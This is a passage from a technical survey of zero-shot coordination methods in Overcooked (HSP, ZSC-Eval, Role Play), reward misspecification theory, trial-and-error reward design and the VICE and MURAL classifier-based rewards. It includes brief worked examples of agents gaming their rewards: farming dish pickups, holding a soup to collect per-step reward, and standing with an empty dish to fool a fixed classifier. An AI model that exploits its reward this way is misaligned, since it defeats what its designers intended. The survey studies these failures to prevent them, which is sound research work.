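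The dish script is a more curious case because no weight in Counter Circuit concerns putting things on counters. However, a cook who earns 10 points for each dish taken from the dispenser has to put one down before taking the next. A designer would try to prevent this exploit in a shaping reward, but here it probably gives the pool a useful partner.

HSP gained little or nothing with the learned human models, finishing about half a soup ahead of the best other method in Asymmetric Advantages and level with it elsewhere. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the models, which show a much narrower range of behaviour than the people they imitate. The results with real people in Counter Circuit support this explanation. HSP was slightly behind the maximum-entropy method with the human model there, but about one soup per game ahead with people. It also passed onions over the middle counter more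 often when playing with people.

For that experiment, 60 volunteers, 12 per kitchen, first played freely with all four agents and ranked them. They then played 24 games, aiming for the highest score. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed because people in earlier trials had disliked partners so fast that they could contribute little. In free play, the volunteers preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where the maximum-entropy agent came first.

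In Distant Tomato, HSP had the lowest average score with people, although the differences are small compared with the variation between games. It was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a pot of tomatoes, which it did 1.41 times per game on average. But people who are playing for points have good reason to make onion soup, so this skill rarely helped. Free play is a better test of whether an agent can follow someone's preferences, so Yu and colleagues treat the volunteers' ranking as the main measure, on which HSP did well.

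In another test of the pool's makeup, the researchers skipped the filter and used all 36 partners with hidden rewards plus the 18 ordinary ones. The score with the human model in Counter Circuit fell from 107 to about 84, and they concluded that near-duplicate partners harm the final agent. But using only the 36 partners with hidden rewards gave about 97, even though duplicates made up a larger share of that pool. Something else must be involved, perhaps that the final agent had less practice with each partner in the larger pool.

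### Weights that generate test partners

A search over weights can also produce partners for testing an agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build *ZSC-Eval*, a test of zero-shot coordination. They object to existing tests partly because researchers often make the training and test partners in the same way, so the test partners are not really unfamiliar.

Their partners learn under

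$$r_w = r + \phi^\top w, \qquad |w_k| \le 20, \qquad \text{at most 3 weights not zero},$$

where $r$ is the task reward. HSP drops the task reward in about half of its draws, but here it always remains, to discourage sabotage. The limit of three events is meant to rule out very strange behaviour. These precautions are not complete, because the task reward may count for only a tenth of its usual value while a delivery costs 20 points. Wang and colleagues therefore also discard any partner that cannot complete a single delivery with an agent trained specially for it.

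That specially trained agent approximates the partner's *best response*, the policy that earns the highest task return with this partner. Wang and colleagues use it to select the test partners, because two partners can behave differently and still require the same thing of a teammate. For example, if one cook refuses to touch dishes and another refuses to pick up soup, both need someone else to plate and serve, so testing with both would examine the same skill twice.

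*Best-response diversity* therefore compares the best responses. Each best response is summarised by a vector $\theta_i$ of its event counts, and the diversity of a set is the determinant of the matrix with entries $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$. For two vectors of length 1, this is

$$\det K = 1 - (\theta_1 \cdot \theta_2)^2,$$

which is 0 if the best responses have the same event profile and 1 if they have no events in common. A similarity of 0.8 gives 0.36. From up to 194 candidates, the program samples sets with probability proportional to this determinant, and keeps the best set it finds. It then adds earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners, which brings the number to 20 or 30 depending on the kitchen.

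The score also depends on the best responses. *Best-response proximity* divides the return that an agent earns with a partner by the return that the partner's best response earns:

$$\frac{J(\pi, \pi_w)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\pi_w), \pi_w)}.$$

If an agent earns 60 points with a weak partner, and the best response to that partner earns 80, the agent scores 0.75. If it earns 150 with a strong partner, and the best response earns 250, it scores only 0.6 despite the higher return. Wang and colleagues average the middle half of these ratios, so a few extreme partners cannot determine the result. Dividing by the best response's return keeps strong partners from dominating the average, but it makes every score depend on how well the best responses were trained.

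### Agreement with human players

To check the test against people, Wang and colleagues recruited 152 participants and obtained valid data from 145. Each played 14 one-minute rounds, with seven agents in two kitchens, without knowing which method had produced which agent. The published comparison ranks five of the methods by their results with people and by three automatic tests, and gives the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

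| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Learned human models | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents from ordinary self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With five methods, a correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent methods. Only 5 of the 120 possible orderings agree with the human ranking at least that well, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But plain self-play came last in every ranking, which makes some agreement easy, and in Coordination Ring the learned human models matched the human ranking equally well. The main evidence for the new test therefore comes from Counter Circuit, where testing with self-play agents gave a ranking almost unrelated to the human one.

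ZSC-Eval may also favour HSP, because HSP makes half of its training partners in nearly the same way as ZSC-Eval makes its test partners, and Wang and colleagues adapted HSP's software for their own. HSP came first in 48% of their Overcooked comparisons, compared with 30% for the maximum-entropy method. In Coordination Ring, the automatic test ranked HSP second and people ranked it third. In Counter Circuit, both ranked it first of the five, so the test's similarity to HSP doesn't fully explain HSP's lead, though it could explain part of it.

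The test can be used in other games if someone supplies a new event list. Wang and colleagues varied the weights for passing, catching and shooting in a football exercise in which three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. Self-play scored 0.20 and HSP, which trains with random event weights, scored 0.80. Four other methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81, with widely overlapping error ranges, so random event weights gave no visible advantage over them, even though the test partners were made in the same way.

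### One agent with many roles

A pool holds only as many habits as the designer can afford to train. *Role Play* avoids the pool by giving the weights to the agent as an input. Long, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Role Play*, reduce each weight to three settings, "hate", "neutral" and "like", and train a single network under

$$r^i + \sum_k z_k^i E_k, \qquad z_k^i \in \{-1, 0, 1\}.$$

Here $E_k$ is a fixed number of points for event $k$, such as 5 for picking up a soup and 10 for a delivery. The settings $z^i$ are the agent's *role*, which changes from one trial to the next. Seven events allow $3^7 = 2{,}187$ roles, so the agent encounters many more combinations than a pool of 36 could contain. A second network learns to predict the partner's role from what has happened so far, and the agent uses this prediction to choose its actions.

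The comparison methods each trained 16 partners before training a final agent. Long and colleagues report that their single network did better than HSP when paired with scripted partners in Counter Circuit, though some scores vary widely. They did not test it with people. Sharing one network may also make partners less distinct than separate training would, because the network may handle different roles in similar ways.

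Role Play also works when the weights apply to the players' rewards instead of to events. In CleanUp, a game in which someone has to clean a river before apples will grow, an agent's role determines how much it values its own reward and the other player's. When an agent whose role valued both played with a selfish partner, their collective reward was 23.4, compared with 11.6 for the best of the other methods. Those methods were not designed for games with conflicting interests, so the comparison favours Role Play.

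### Searching for useful shaping again

In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) return to weights that help an agent learn its task. They point out that two developers may want the same outcome but shape their agents' rewards differently. Each reward has six weights between 0 and 10. Three are for events (putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish, picking up a soup), and three are for being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or a soup. No weight is negative, so the search cannot produce a reward that penalizes a step.

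They chose ten sets of weights in each of four ways:

- *Random* draws each weight independently.
- The *stratified grid* divides the range of each weight into ten equal parts and uses every part exactly once, so the ten sets cover the range evenly.
- The *surrogate network* learns from 41 earlier training runs to predict the task return that a set of weights will lead to, and picks the most promising of 1,000 random sets.
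- In the fourth, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the same 41 results and the game's code, and proposes ten sets that should perform well and differ from one another.

For each of ten sets of weights, the researchers trained a group of agents and one additional agent that plays well with the whole group. The ten additional agents then vote on every action. The table gives their average task return in three kitchens when they play with unfamiliar partners trained under other random weights.

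| Method | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Surrogate network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Same weights, ten agents voting | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Same weights, one agent | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| HSP, one agent | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |

Voting alone more than triples the score in Random3, so the other methods should be compared with ten voting agents that share the same weights. Varying the weights still improves on that baseline by 27% to 119%. The table includes HSP only as a single agent, so it doesn't show how ten HSP agents would have scored. All the test partners were trained agents, so the gains may not carry over to people.

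The stratified grid uses no earlier results, yet it matches the surrogate network in one kitchen and beats it in another. The weights the network selected explain why 41 training runs improve the results so little. They averaged 9.6 for ingredients in the pot, 9.5 for dishes and 9.7 for soups, all close to the maximum. In effect, the search showed that strong rewards help for the three events that the game's native shaping already includes.

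### What the search costs, and what it cannot reach

According to its list of settings, HSP needs $36 \times 10 = 360$ million steps for the partners with hidden rewards, about 60 million for the six ordinary agents and 100 million for the final agent. The total is roughly 520 million steps for one kitchen, compared with 220 million for a method that trains 12 ordinary partners. If every policy takes 100 million steps, the figure given in the paper's text, the total is 4.3 billion. Yu and colleagues describe the amount of training required as a major limitation. They also found that the final training was unstable with only 50 or 100 games in parallel, because the partners behave so differently, so they used 300.

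Longer event lists make the search much harder. In Distant Tomato, the eleven weights can be combined in 34,992 ways, so 36 draws sample about one in a thousand. Larger teams also require more testing. In the football exercise, six test partners form 168 combinations, and best-response proximity requires a best response for each combination.

More computation would not remove the main restriction, which follows from the form of the reward. The return of a policy under hidden weights $w$ is

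$$J_w(\pi) = w^\top \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

where $\mu(\pi)$ contains the discounted count of each event. If two policies have the same counts, they earn the same return under every possible $w$, and no search over weights can favour one of them. Adding the task reward does not help if both deliver the same soups. In Coordination Ring, a cook who always walks clockwise and one who always walks anticlockwise can pick up, place and deliver the same things equally often. Yet which way a partner walks matters a great deal to anyone sharing that kitchen.

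The fixed list limits the habits a designer can ask for, but it doesn't limit the final agent in the same way. Volunteers in Coordination Ring reported that HSP was the only agent that made way for them, although no event on the list concerns making way. HSP presumably learnt this from the task reward, because a blocked corridor means fewer soups, and from partners who got in its way for other reasons.

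Both groups acknowledge that writing the list of events requires knowing the task well, and their measures of diversity use the same list. HSP's filter and best-response diversity both count events, so a pool in which every agent walks clockwise can appear as varied as one in which agents walk in both directions.

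## What a list of events leaves out

If two policies have equal discounted counts for every event on a list, as the clockwise and anticlockwise cooks in Coordination Ring do, they get the same discounted return however the events are weighted. If the counts differ for some event $k$, a reward for that event alone favours the policy with the higher count. A list of $m$ events thus reduces an agent's behaviour to $m$ numbers, and leaves out only the differences that don't change those numbers.

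### Two cooks with the same counts

Suppose a kitchen has a short corridor that takes 8 steps and a longer way around that takes 16 (the distances are invented). A cook has just put the third onion in the pot, and the soup will be ready in 20 steps. The cook's partner has picked up a dish at the far end of the corridor and needs to reach the pot by then. A considerate cook moves one cell to the side and waits, while an obstructive cook moves one cell into the corridor and waits.

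In both cases the partner arrives in time to take out the soup, and every pickup, placement and delivery happens at the same step. The event counts and the task return are therefore equal, with or without discounting. But over ten soups, the obstructive cook's partner walks 80 extra steps, a fifth of the episode.

Wang and colleagues include standing still among their events, with a weight of −0.1, 0 or 0.1. That doesn't help here, because both cooks stand still for equally long and differ only in where. In one of their kitchens, Blocked Corridor, a passage one person wide joins the two halves. They consider this their most challenging layout, but their list has no event for blocking the way or clearing it.

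The reward can reflect the obstruction once it reduces the number of soups delivered. If the pot held tomato soup, which cooks in 10 steps, the partner would arrive 6 steps late each time, and the considerate cook would earn more reward for deliveries. A designer could also add an event for blocking, but a program to detect it would be hard to write. A cook in a corridor is only in the way if someone wants to pass, so the program would have to work out where the partner is going.

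### What an unrestricted reward can express

This is consistent with the lemma of Yu and colleagues that some hidden reward exists for every fixed way of playing, because the lemma allows a reward with many more numbers than a list of events has. In a small kitchen with ten floor cells and one pot, two cooks can stand in 90 arrangements and face in 16 combinations of directions. Each holds nothing, an onion, a dish or a soup, which gives another 16 combinations, and the pot has 24 conditions if we count every step of cooking. That makes 552,960 states even if the counters stay empty. With six actions in each state, an unrestricted reward for one cook has about 3.3 million numbers to set, compared with the six that HSP draws.

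For the unrestricted reward to reproduce a given cook's behaviour, only the comparisons between the six actions in each state have to be fixed, which takes five numbers per state. In their proof, Yu and colleagues can choose the sixth freely. Infinitely many hidden rewards therefore lead to the same behaviour, and even perfect knowledge of how someone plays would not reveal which one they have.

The lemma depends on the bonus for random behaviour that Yu and colleagues add to the return in the proof. Without the bonus, the lemma would be trivial, because a reward of zero makes every policy optimal, and an event list can produce that reward with all its weights at zero. The important difference is that an unrestricted reward can make the considerate cook's policy better than another policy with the same event counts. Weights on the list give both policies the same total reward, so only the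 bonus separates them, and it favours the more random one.

Yu and colleagues also prove that, for a suitable distribution of hidden rewards, an agent trained with the resulting partners does almost as well with people as the best possible agent. This is a statement about existence. The proof constructs the distribution from the way people actually play, which is what the designer doesn't know, and it divides every action probability into steps of $1/K$, where

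$$K \ge \frac{4\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$K$ is 240,000 for six actions, a maximum reward of 20, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a permitted loss $\varepsilon$ of 20 points. Neither the lemma nor this result covers a player who takes the other route because they remember being blocked a minute ago.

### Whether a few events are enough

How well event-based rewards work in practice depends on which events are listed. Wang and colleagues concede that it is hard to list every relevant event and that these rewards may not fully represent the partners an agent will meet.

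Yu and colleagues defend the short list by saying that a few features can typically describe what people prefer in Overcooked, such as handling certain objects or delivering a soup. Their own user study allows a test of this, because they summarise what the volunteers noticed in four kitchens:

| Kitchen | What the volunteers noticed | Does a weight in the search describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Players blocking each other | No |
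| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the middle counter | No |
| Distant Tomato | Going along with a partner who wants tomatoes | Yes |
| Many Orders | Using the middle pot | No |

In Many Orders, the search rewards picking up a soup but treats all three pots alike. In Counter Circuit, it has no weight for putting an onion on a counter or taking one off. Only the preference for tomatoes corresponds to the weights, so the list of events poorly describes what these people cared about.

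HSP nevertheless did well on all four points. In Many Orders, it took 5.64 soups per game from the middle pot, compared with 1.33 to 2.03 for the other agents. In Coordination Ring, only HSP made way. Two of the other agents tended to take a dish and wait beside the pot as soon as it was full, and would neither take a detour nor let the human player through. Passing onions, using a third pot and making way all lead to more soups, so an agent can learn them from the task reward without any event for them. The short list of events was enough for training in these kitchens, but this doesn't show that it would be enough for habits that people value and that don't produce soup.

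The evidence is limited, with only 12 volunteers per kitchen. Those in Coordination Ring called blocking the most annoying problem but still preferred the maximum-entropy agent to HSP, so something else must have mattered to them. A more direct test, which neither group reports, would fit event weights to recorded human games and check how well those weights predict the players' next moves.

### When an omission does unlimited harm

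The obstructive cook costs its partner some extra walking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when leaving something out of a reward does harm without limit. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives a machine a reward that depends on only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. They make four assumptions:

- The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute in the state $s$.
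- Resources are limited. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The machine's reward rises with every attribute it includes, and the machine pushes it as high as it can go.

Lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for an included one, so if the machine settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. This may be harmless if the lowest level isn't very bad.

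The main theorem assumes that, for every level $u$, the set of possible states at least as good as $u$ is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Then for any incomplete reward and any $u$, however low, the person ends up below $u$ if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, not every incomplete reward is certain to cause harm.

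A small example shows what the condition does. Let there be two attributes with $x + y \le 0$, so that at the limit one can rise only if the other falls, and let

$$U = -e^{-x} - e^{-y}.$$

At $x = y = 0$, the utility is −2. A machine rewarded only for $x$ lowers $y$ as far as possible. If $y$ cannot go below −3, the utility ends at −20.1, and if the limit is −5, it ends at −148.4. The loss can grow without limit because each additional unit of $x$ is worth less to the person while each lost unit of $y$ hurts more. If the utility were $x + y$, the same machine would do no harm, because every trade would leave the sum at zero. The states with a sum between $u$ and zero would then form an unbounded strip, which is not compact.

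Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. If the system is rewarded for revenue and engagement and raises them equally, utility rises to 20 when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. The fall ends there because negative numbers also have positive squares, so pushing diversity and well-being below zero frees no resources. The example shows how optimisation can go too far, but it doesn't show unlimited loss, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case of their theorem.

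One way to avoid the harm is for the machine to keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its reward is a real gain. This is difficult because there are many omitted attributes and most of them are unknown.

The person can instead keep revising the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

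the utility gained per unit of resources. If the reward contains the $J$ most sensitive attributes, small improvements in it also raise the person's utility, provided that the machine sacrifices omitted attributes only where this serves the included ones. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 1/2 and the others with 1/14, so the designers have at first chosen the right reward. At 5 each, all four sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop, which in this case is the best possible state. But to follow this rule, they have to know how much each attribute matters at the moment, including those the reward omits.

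The theorem applies only partly to Overcooked. A bad partner can do limited damage in 400 steps, so the loss can't be unlimited. The attributes also don't always compete for resources, since a clear corridor helps the team make soup. Where they do compete, the first result is still a useful warning. If stepping aside used even one step that the considerate cook could have spent on onions, training on the listed events would tend to remove the habit.

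### How people design rewards

Designers of rewards for self-driving cars use the same kind of list. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers how they had designed their rewards. Researchers behind eight publications described their process, and all had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of attributes, then adjusted the weights or changed the attributes until the algorithm learned a policy that satisfied them. Unlike a search over weights, this process can repair an incomplete list, but only if the designer notices the problem in the behaviour the agent happens to learn.

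Other researchers often can't check the result. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending an episode. They had to get the details missing from the other nine from the authors. They also knew of no research on the effects of designing rewards by trial and error.

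Three members of that group later took part in such a study, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). It confirmed that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, both in computer experiments and when experts designed rewards under controlled conditions. A reward that has worked with one algorithm may therefore contain mistakes that would show up with another.

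Booth and colleagues also found that experts typically set rewards by judging how good each action is in each state, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. In an invented example, a designer gives 20 points per step for delivering a soup, 1 for carrying one and 0 for wandering about. This ranks the actions correctly, but a cook who never delivers a soup can earn more than one who does. If every soup takes 5 steps to carry, ten deliveries earn 250 points, while picking up a soup at step 40 and holding it for the remaining 360 steps earns 360.

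One response is to compare whole stretches of behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between distributions of trajectories, where a trajectory is the record of what happens in an episode. The metric could expose the problem with the two cooks, since a person would prefer one of them while every event reward gives them the same score, but only if someone thought to show the person both. It can also mislead the designer if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person wants.

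### Reading a written reward as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different response in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one and doesn't take it literally. If $\tilde w$ are the weights that the designer wrote, $M$ is the environment the designer had in mind and $w$ are the intended weights, Bayes' rule gives

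$$P(w \mid \tilde w, M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w, M)\, P(w).$$

The first factor on the right is large if an agent that follows $\tilde w$ in $M$ would behave well according to $w$. This assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work in the environments they consider.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for an onion-only kitchen that doesn't mention tomatoes. Because no tomato ever appears in that kitchen, the designer would have been equally likely to write this reward if the intended weight for tomatoes were −10, 0 or 10. An agent that takes this into account stays as uncertain about tomatoes as it was before, so when it moves to Distant Tomato, it has a reason to be careful with them or to ask. An agent that reads the reward literally gives tomatoes a weight of zero and is certain that they don't matter.

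Later methods in this line are meant to make the evidence more informative. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, and the computer combines these into a distribution over the true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that chooses the next environment for the designer to consider. In driving simulations with six starting environments, this method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, a nearly empty road with only two human-driven vehicles, the written reward caused the autonomous car to crash.

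The designer in those driving experiments was a program with known true weights, so some choice of weights could always express the intended reward. Real designers can't be sure that any choice of weights will express what they want. Inverse reward design helps when a feature is on the list but its weight is uncertain. If the candidate rewards differ only in how they weight the same events, the considerate cook and the obstructive cook earn equal returns under all of them. The agent then has no reason to prefer either cook's behavior or to ask which is better, even when it is uncertain about the weights.

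## Learning the success event from examples: variational inverse control

A person who can't write a program to detect a blocked corridor can usually still recognize one in a picture. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE; Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) relies on this ability. A person provides examples of the outcome they want, and a neural network learns from them to estimate the probability that a given situation is such an outcome. The agent's reward comes from this estimate.

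In VICE, an event is an outcome such as "the floor is clean", and the program only has a probability for it, whereas a hand-written detector returns 1 or 0 for an event on a designer's list. The network learns $p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t)$ from the examples, where $e_t = 1$ means that the event occurs at step $t$. The agent never needs to find out whether the event really occurred. Fu and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot, which gets no signal that a room is clean and has to judge this from its sensors.

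### Rewards as probabilities

Any reward can be turned into the probability of an event by setting

$$p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{r(s_t, a_t)}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad r(s_t, a_t) = \log p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so we first have to shift the rewards so that the highest is 0. In Overcooked, we can subtract 20 from the task reward at every step. The reward is then 0 for a step with a delivery and −20 for any other step, which correspond to probabilities of 1 and about two in a billion. This shift doesn't change the ranking of policies if every episode has the same length.

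*Control as inference* uses such probabilities to choose actions. It assumes that the desired event has happened and asks which actions the agent probably took. Bayes' rule gives the answer. If all actions were equally likely before we knew about the event, then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{p(\text{event} \mid s, a)}{\sum_{a'} p(\text{event} \mid s, a')}.$$

If one action makes the event three times as likely as another does, the agent therefore chooses it three times as often. If we write $Q(s, a)$ for $\log p(\text{event} \mid s, a)$, then $\pi(a \mid s)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s, a)}$. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the logarithm of the average of $e^{Q(s,a)}$ over the available actions. If three of a cook's six actions lead to success, that average is 1/2, and if only one does, it is 1/6. So the agent prefers situations that leave it many ways to succeed. An entropy bonus, which rewards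 random behaviour, has the same effect, and researchers call training with this bonus *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*.

When an action's outcome is random, exact inference can favour risky choices. Suppose one action leads to a state where the event has a probability of 0.4. Another leads to a state where it is 0.9 or to one where it is 0.01, each half the time. Exact inference averages the probabilities, gets 0.455 for the second action and favours it. Fu and colleagues describe this as optimistic and risk-seeking, because assuming success makes lucky outcomes look more likely than they are. They therefore recommend *variational inference*, which keeps the environment's true probabilities and adjusts only the policy. It averages the logarithms of the event probabilities instead, which makes the second action equivalent to a guaranteed probability of about 0.095, so it favours the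 first.

The variational version is right if the logarithms are rewards meant to be added up. But if they describe the chance of success, and only success matters, the cautious agent accepts a 0.4 chance when it could have had 0.455. This matters for cooperation because much of the uncertainty in a shared kitchen comes from the other cook.

### When the event should happen

Besides the event itself, the designer has to decide when it should happen. Fu and colleagues call this choice a *query* and describe three:

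- **ALL**: the event should happen at every step.
- **AT**: it should happen at one particular step.
- **ANY**: it should happen at least once before the episode ends.

Each query has a *backup equation*, which calculates the value of an action from the value of the next state $s'$. For ALL, the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add up:

$$Q(s, a) = \log p(e = 1 \mid s, a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')}\big].$$

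AT uses the same equation but counts the first term only at the chosen step. For ANY, the event can happen now or, failing that, later:

$$Q(s, a) = \log\Big(p(e = 1 \mid s, a) + p(e = 0 \mid s, a)\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]\Big).$$

The choice of query can reverse an agent's preferences. For example, an agent might choose between two options over two steps. With option A, the event has a probability of 0.5 at each step. With option B, it has a probability of 0.9 at the first step and 0.01 at the second.

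| Query | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| ALL | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 |
| AT the first step | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| AT the second step | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| ANY | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901 |

Under ALL, the agent chooses A about 97% of the time, since $0.25 / 0.259 \approx 0.97$. Under ANY, it chooses B only about 55% of the time, since $0.901 / 1.651 \approx 0.55$. The entropy bonus causes this near-even split, and designers usually give it a smaller weight. With a weight of 0.1, the agent would choose B about 86% of the time.

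ALL suits a condition that should always hold, such as a clear corridor, while ANY suits a task that needs doing once. ANY fits Overcooked less well, because a second soup adds nothing to the probability that at least one soup is served. With the shifted reward above, ALL does reflect the number of soups, since each step without a delivery subtracts 20 points. Fu and colleagues point out that the ANY equation covers only future steps, so the agent keeps trying to cause the event after it has already happened, unless the program also tracks the probability that it has.

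"Variational Inverse Control with Events" compares ALL and ANY on two simulated tasks, using handwritten event probabilities that depend on the distance to a target. In Lobber, a robotic arm throws a block at a target. The average distance was about the same for both queries (0.59 for ALL and 0.61 for ANY), but the closest approach was 0.25 with ANY and 0.36 with ALL. This difference is expected, because ANY does not penalise time spent far from the target. However, the evidence is weak, because there were only five runs per query and the spread was about 0.2. The other task, in which a simulated running robot has to reach a position, adds little evidence because the published results are inconsistent. The table gives the ALL agent a minimum distance of 2.01 and an average distance of 1.33, but a minimum can't be larger than the average of the same distances.

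### The learning loop

VICE learns the event probabilities when nobody can write them by hand. It builds on *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Fu and colleagues interpret a full demonstration as an example for the ALL query, because the expert behaves as desired at every step. ANY and AT require only examples of the moment when the event happens, which a person can often provide without knowing how to do the task.

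The loop works as follows:

1. A person supplies success examples. In the original version, each consists of a state and an action.
2. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program records the states and actions.
3. A *discriminator*, which is a classifier, learns to distinguish the success examples from the policy's records.
4. The program uses the discriminator to compute a reward and updates the policy for the chosen query.
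5. The program returns to step 2 with the new policy.

The discriminator has a fixed form,

$$D_\theta(s, a) = \frac{p_\theta(s, a)}{p_\theta(s, a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The program knows $\pi(a \mid s)$, because it is the agent's own policy, so training only has to adjust $p_\theta$, the part that represents the event. The reward is

$$\log D_\theta - \log(1 - D_\theta) = \log p_\theta(s, a) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

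which is the log-probability of the event plus a bonus for actions that the policy rarely takes. Suppose $p_\theta$ is 0.75 for an action and the policy takes it a quarter of the time. Then $D_\theta = 0.75$, and the reward is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. Training makes the action more common. Once the policy takes it three quarters of the time, $D_\theta$ is 0.5 and the reward is zero.

This example also explains the unusual form of the discriminator. When a policy reproduces the examples perfectly, no classifier can tell its behavior from the examples, and an ordinary one converges to 0.5 everywhere, which is useless as a reward. In VICE, an output of 0.5 means that $p_\theta$ equals $\pi$, so the learned event probability can still be recovered.

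The theory doesn't quite match the algorithm. The denominator contains the probability of the policy's action but not how often the policy visits the state. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the negative examples are therefore biased.

### Why retraining makes errors harder to exploit

Training a classifier once on examples of success and failure, then keeping it fixed, is simpler but can reward the wrong behavior, because the agent searches for whatever the classifier scores highly, including situations unlike any in its training data. Suppose a classifier for "soup served" is trained on photographs of deliveries and of random play. Random cooks almost never carry a dish to the serving area, so the classifier may learn to treat any dish there as a success. An agent can then stand there with an empty dish and collect the reward for the rest of the episode.

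*MURAL* (2021) describes a state-only version of the VICE loop that makes the remedy easy to see. Every state the policy visits joins the negative examples, and the classifier trains again. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the best possible classifier gives

$$D(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s) + p_\pi(s)},$$

where $p_E(s)$ is how often $s$ occurs among the success examples and $p_\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits it. The cook with the empty dish doesn't appear in the success examples, so $p_E = 0$, and $D$ falls to zero once the policy's visits enter the training data. The more an agent exploits an error, the more counterexamples it produces.

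Real successes also become negative examples, because the program can't identify which of the policy's states were successes. If a served soup makes up half of the success examples and a tenth of the policy's states, $D$ is about 0.83. If the policy improves until a served soup also makes up half of its states, $D$ drops to 0.5. The examples keep the score of a real success well above zero, but only for the kinds of success they include. If a kitchen has two serving windows and every photograph shows the left one, $p_E$ is zero at the right window. When the agent learns to serve there, the classifier learns to treat these deliveries as failures.

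Having few examples causes a similar problem. A large network can memorise ten photographs and score everything else as failure, so the reward no longer guides the agent towards success. Retraining also can't correct an error that isn't visible in the input. If the camera can't see into the bowl, empty and full bowls look the same in both sets of examples.

### The first experiments

Fu and colleagues tested the full loop on three simulated tasks. In Maze, the agent moves a point to a goal and sees only an image from above. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to crawl to a place 3 metres away. In Pusher, a robotic arm uses images and joint readings to push a cylinder to a goal. They provided 1,000 success examples for Maze, 500 for Ant and 10,000 for Pusher.

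One comparison method trained a classifier once, on the same successes and on states from a random policy. Another gave the agent a true success signal, a reward of 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

| Task and query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
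| Maze, ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant, ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier and the ANY query, the ant finished farther from the goal on average than it had started. VICE brought it to within about 0.6 metres of the goal. In Maze, the difference between the two methods was small compared with the variation between runs.

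More surprisingly, VICE beat the true success signal in Pusher and apparently in Ant, where results with the true signal varied a lot. The true signal is sparse, but a learned probability can rise gradually as the agent gets closer to the goal, so it works like a shaping reward. In Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward that used the distances between the arm, the block and the goal. A robot with only a camera image could not compute those distances. The choice between ALL and ANY made little difference to VICE in any of the three tasks.

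### Asking a person about doubtful cases

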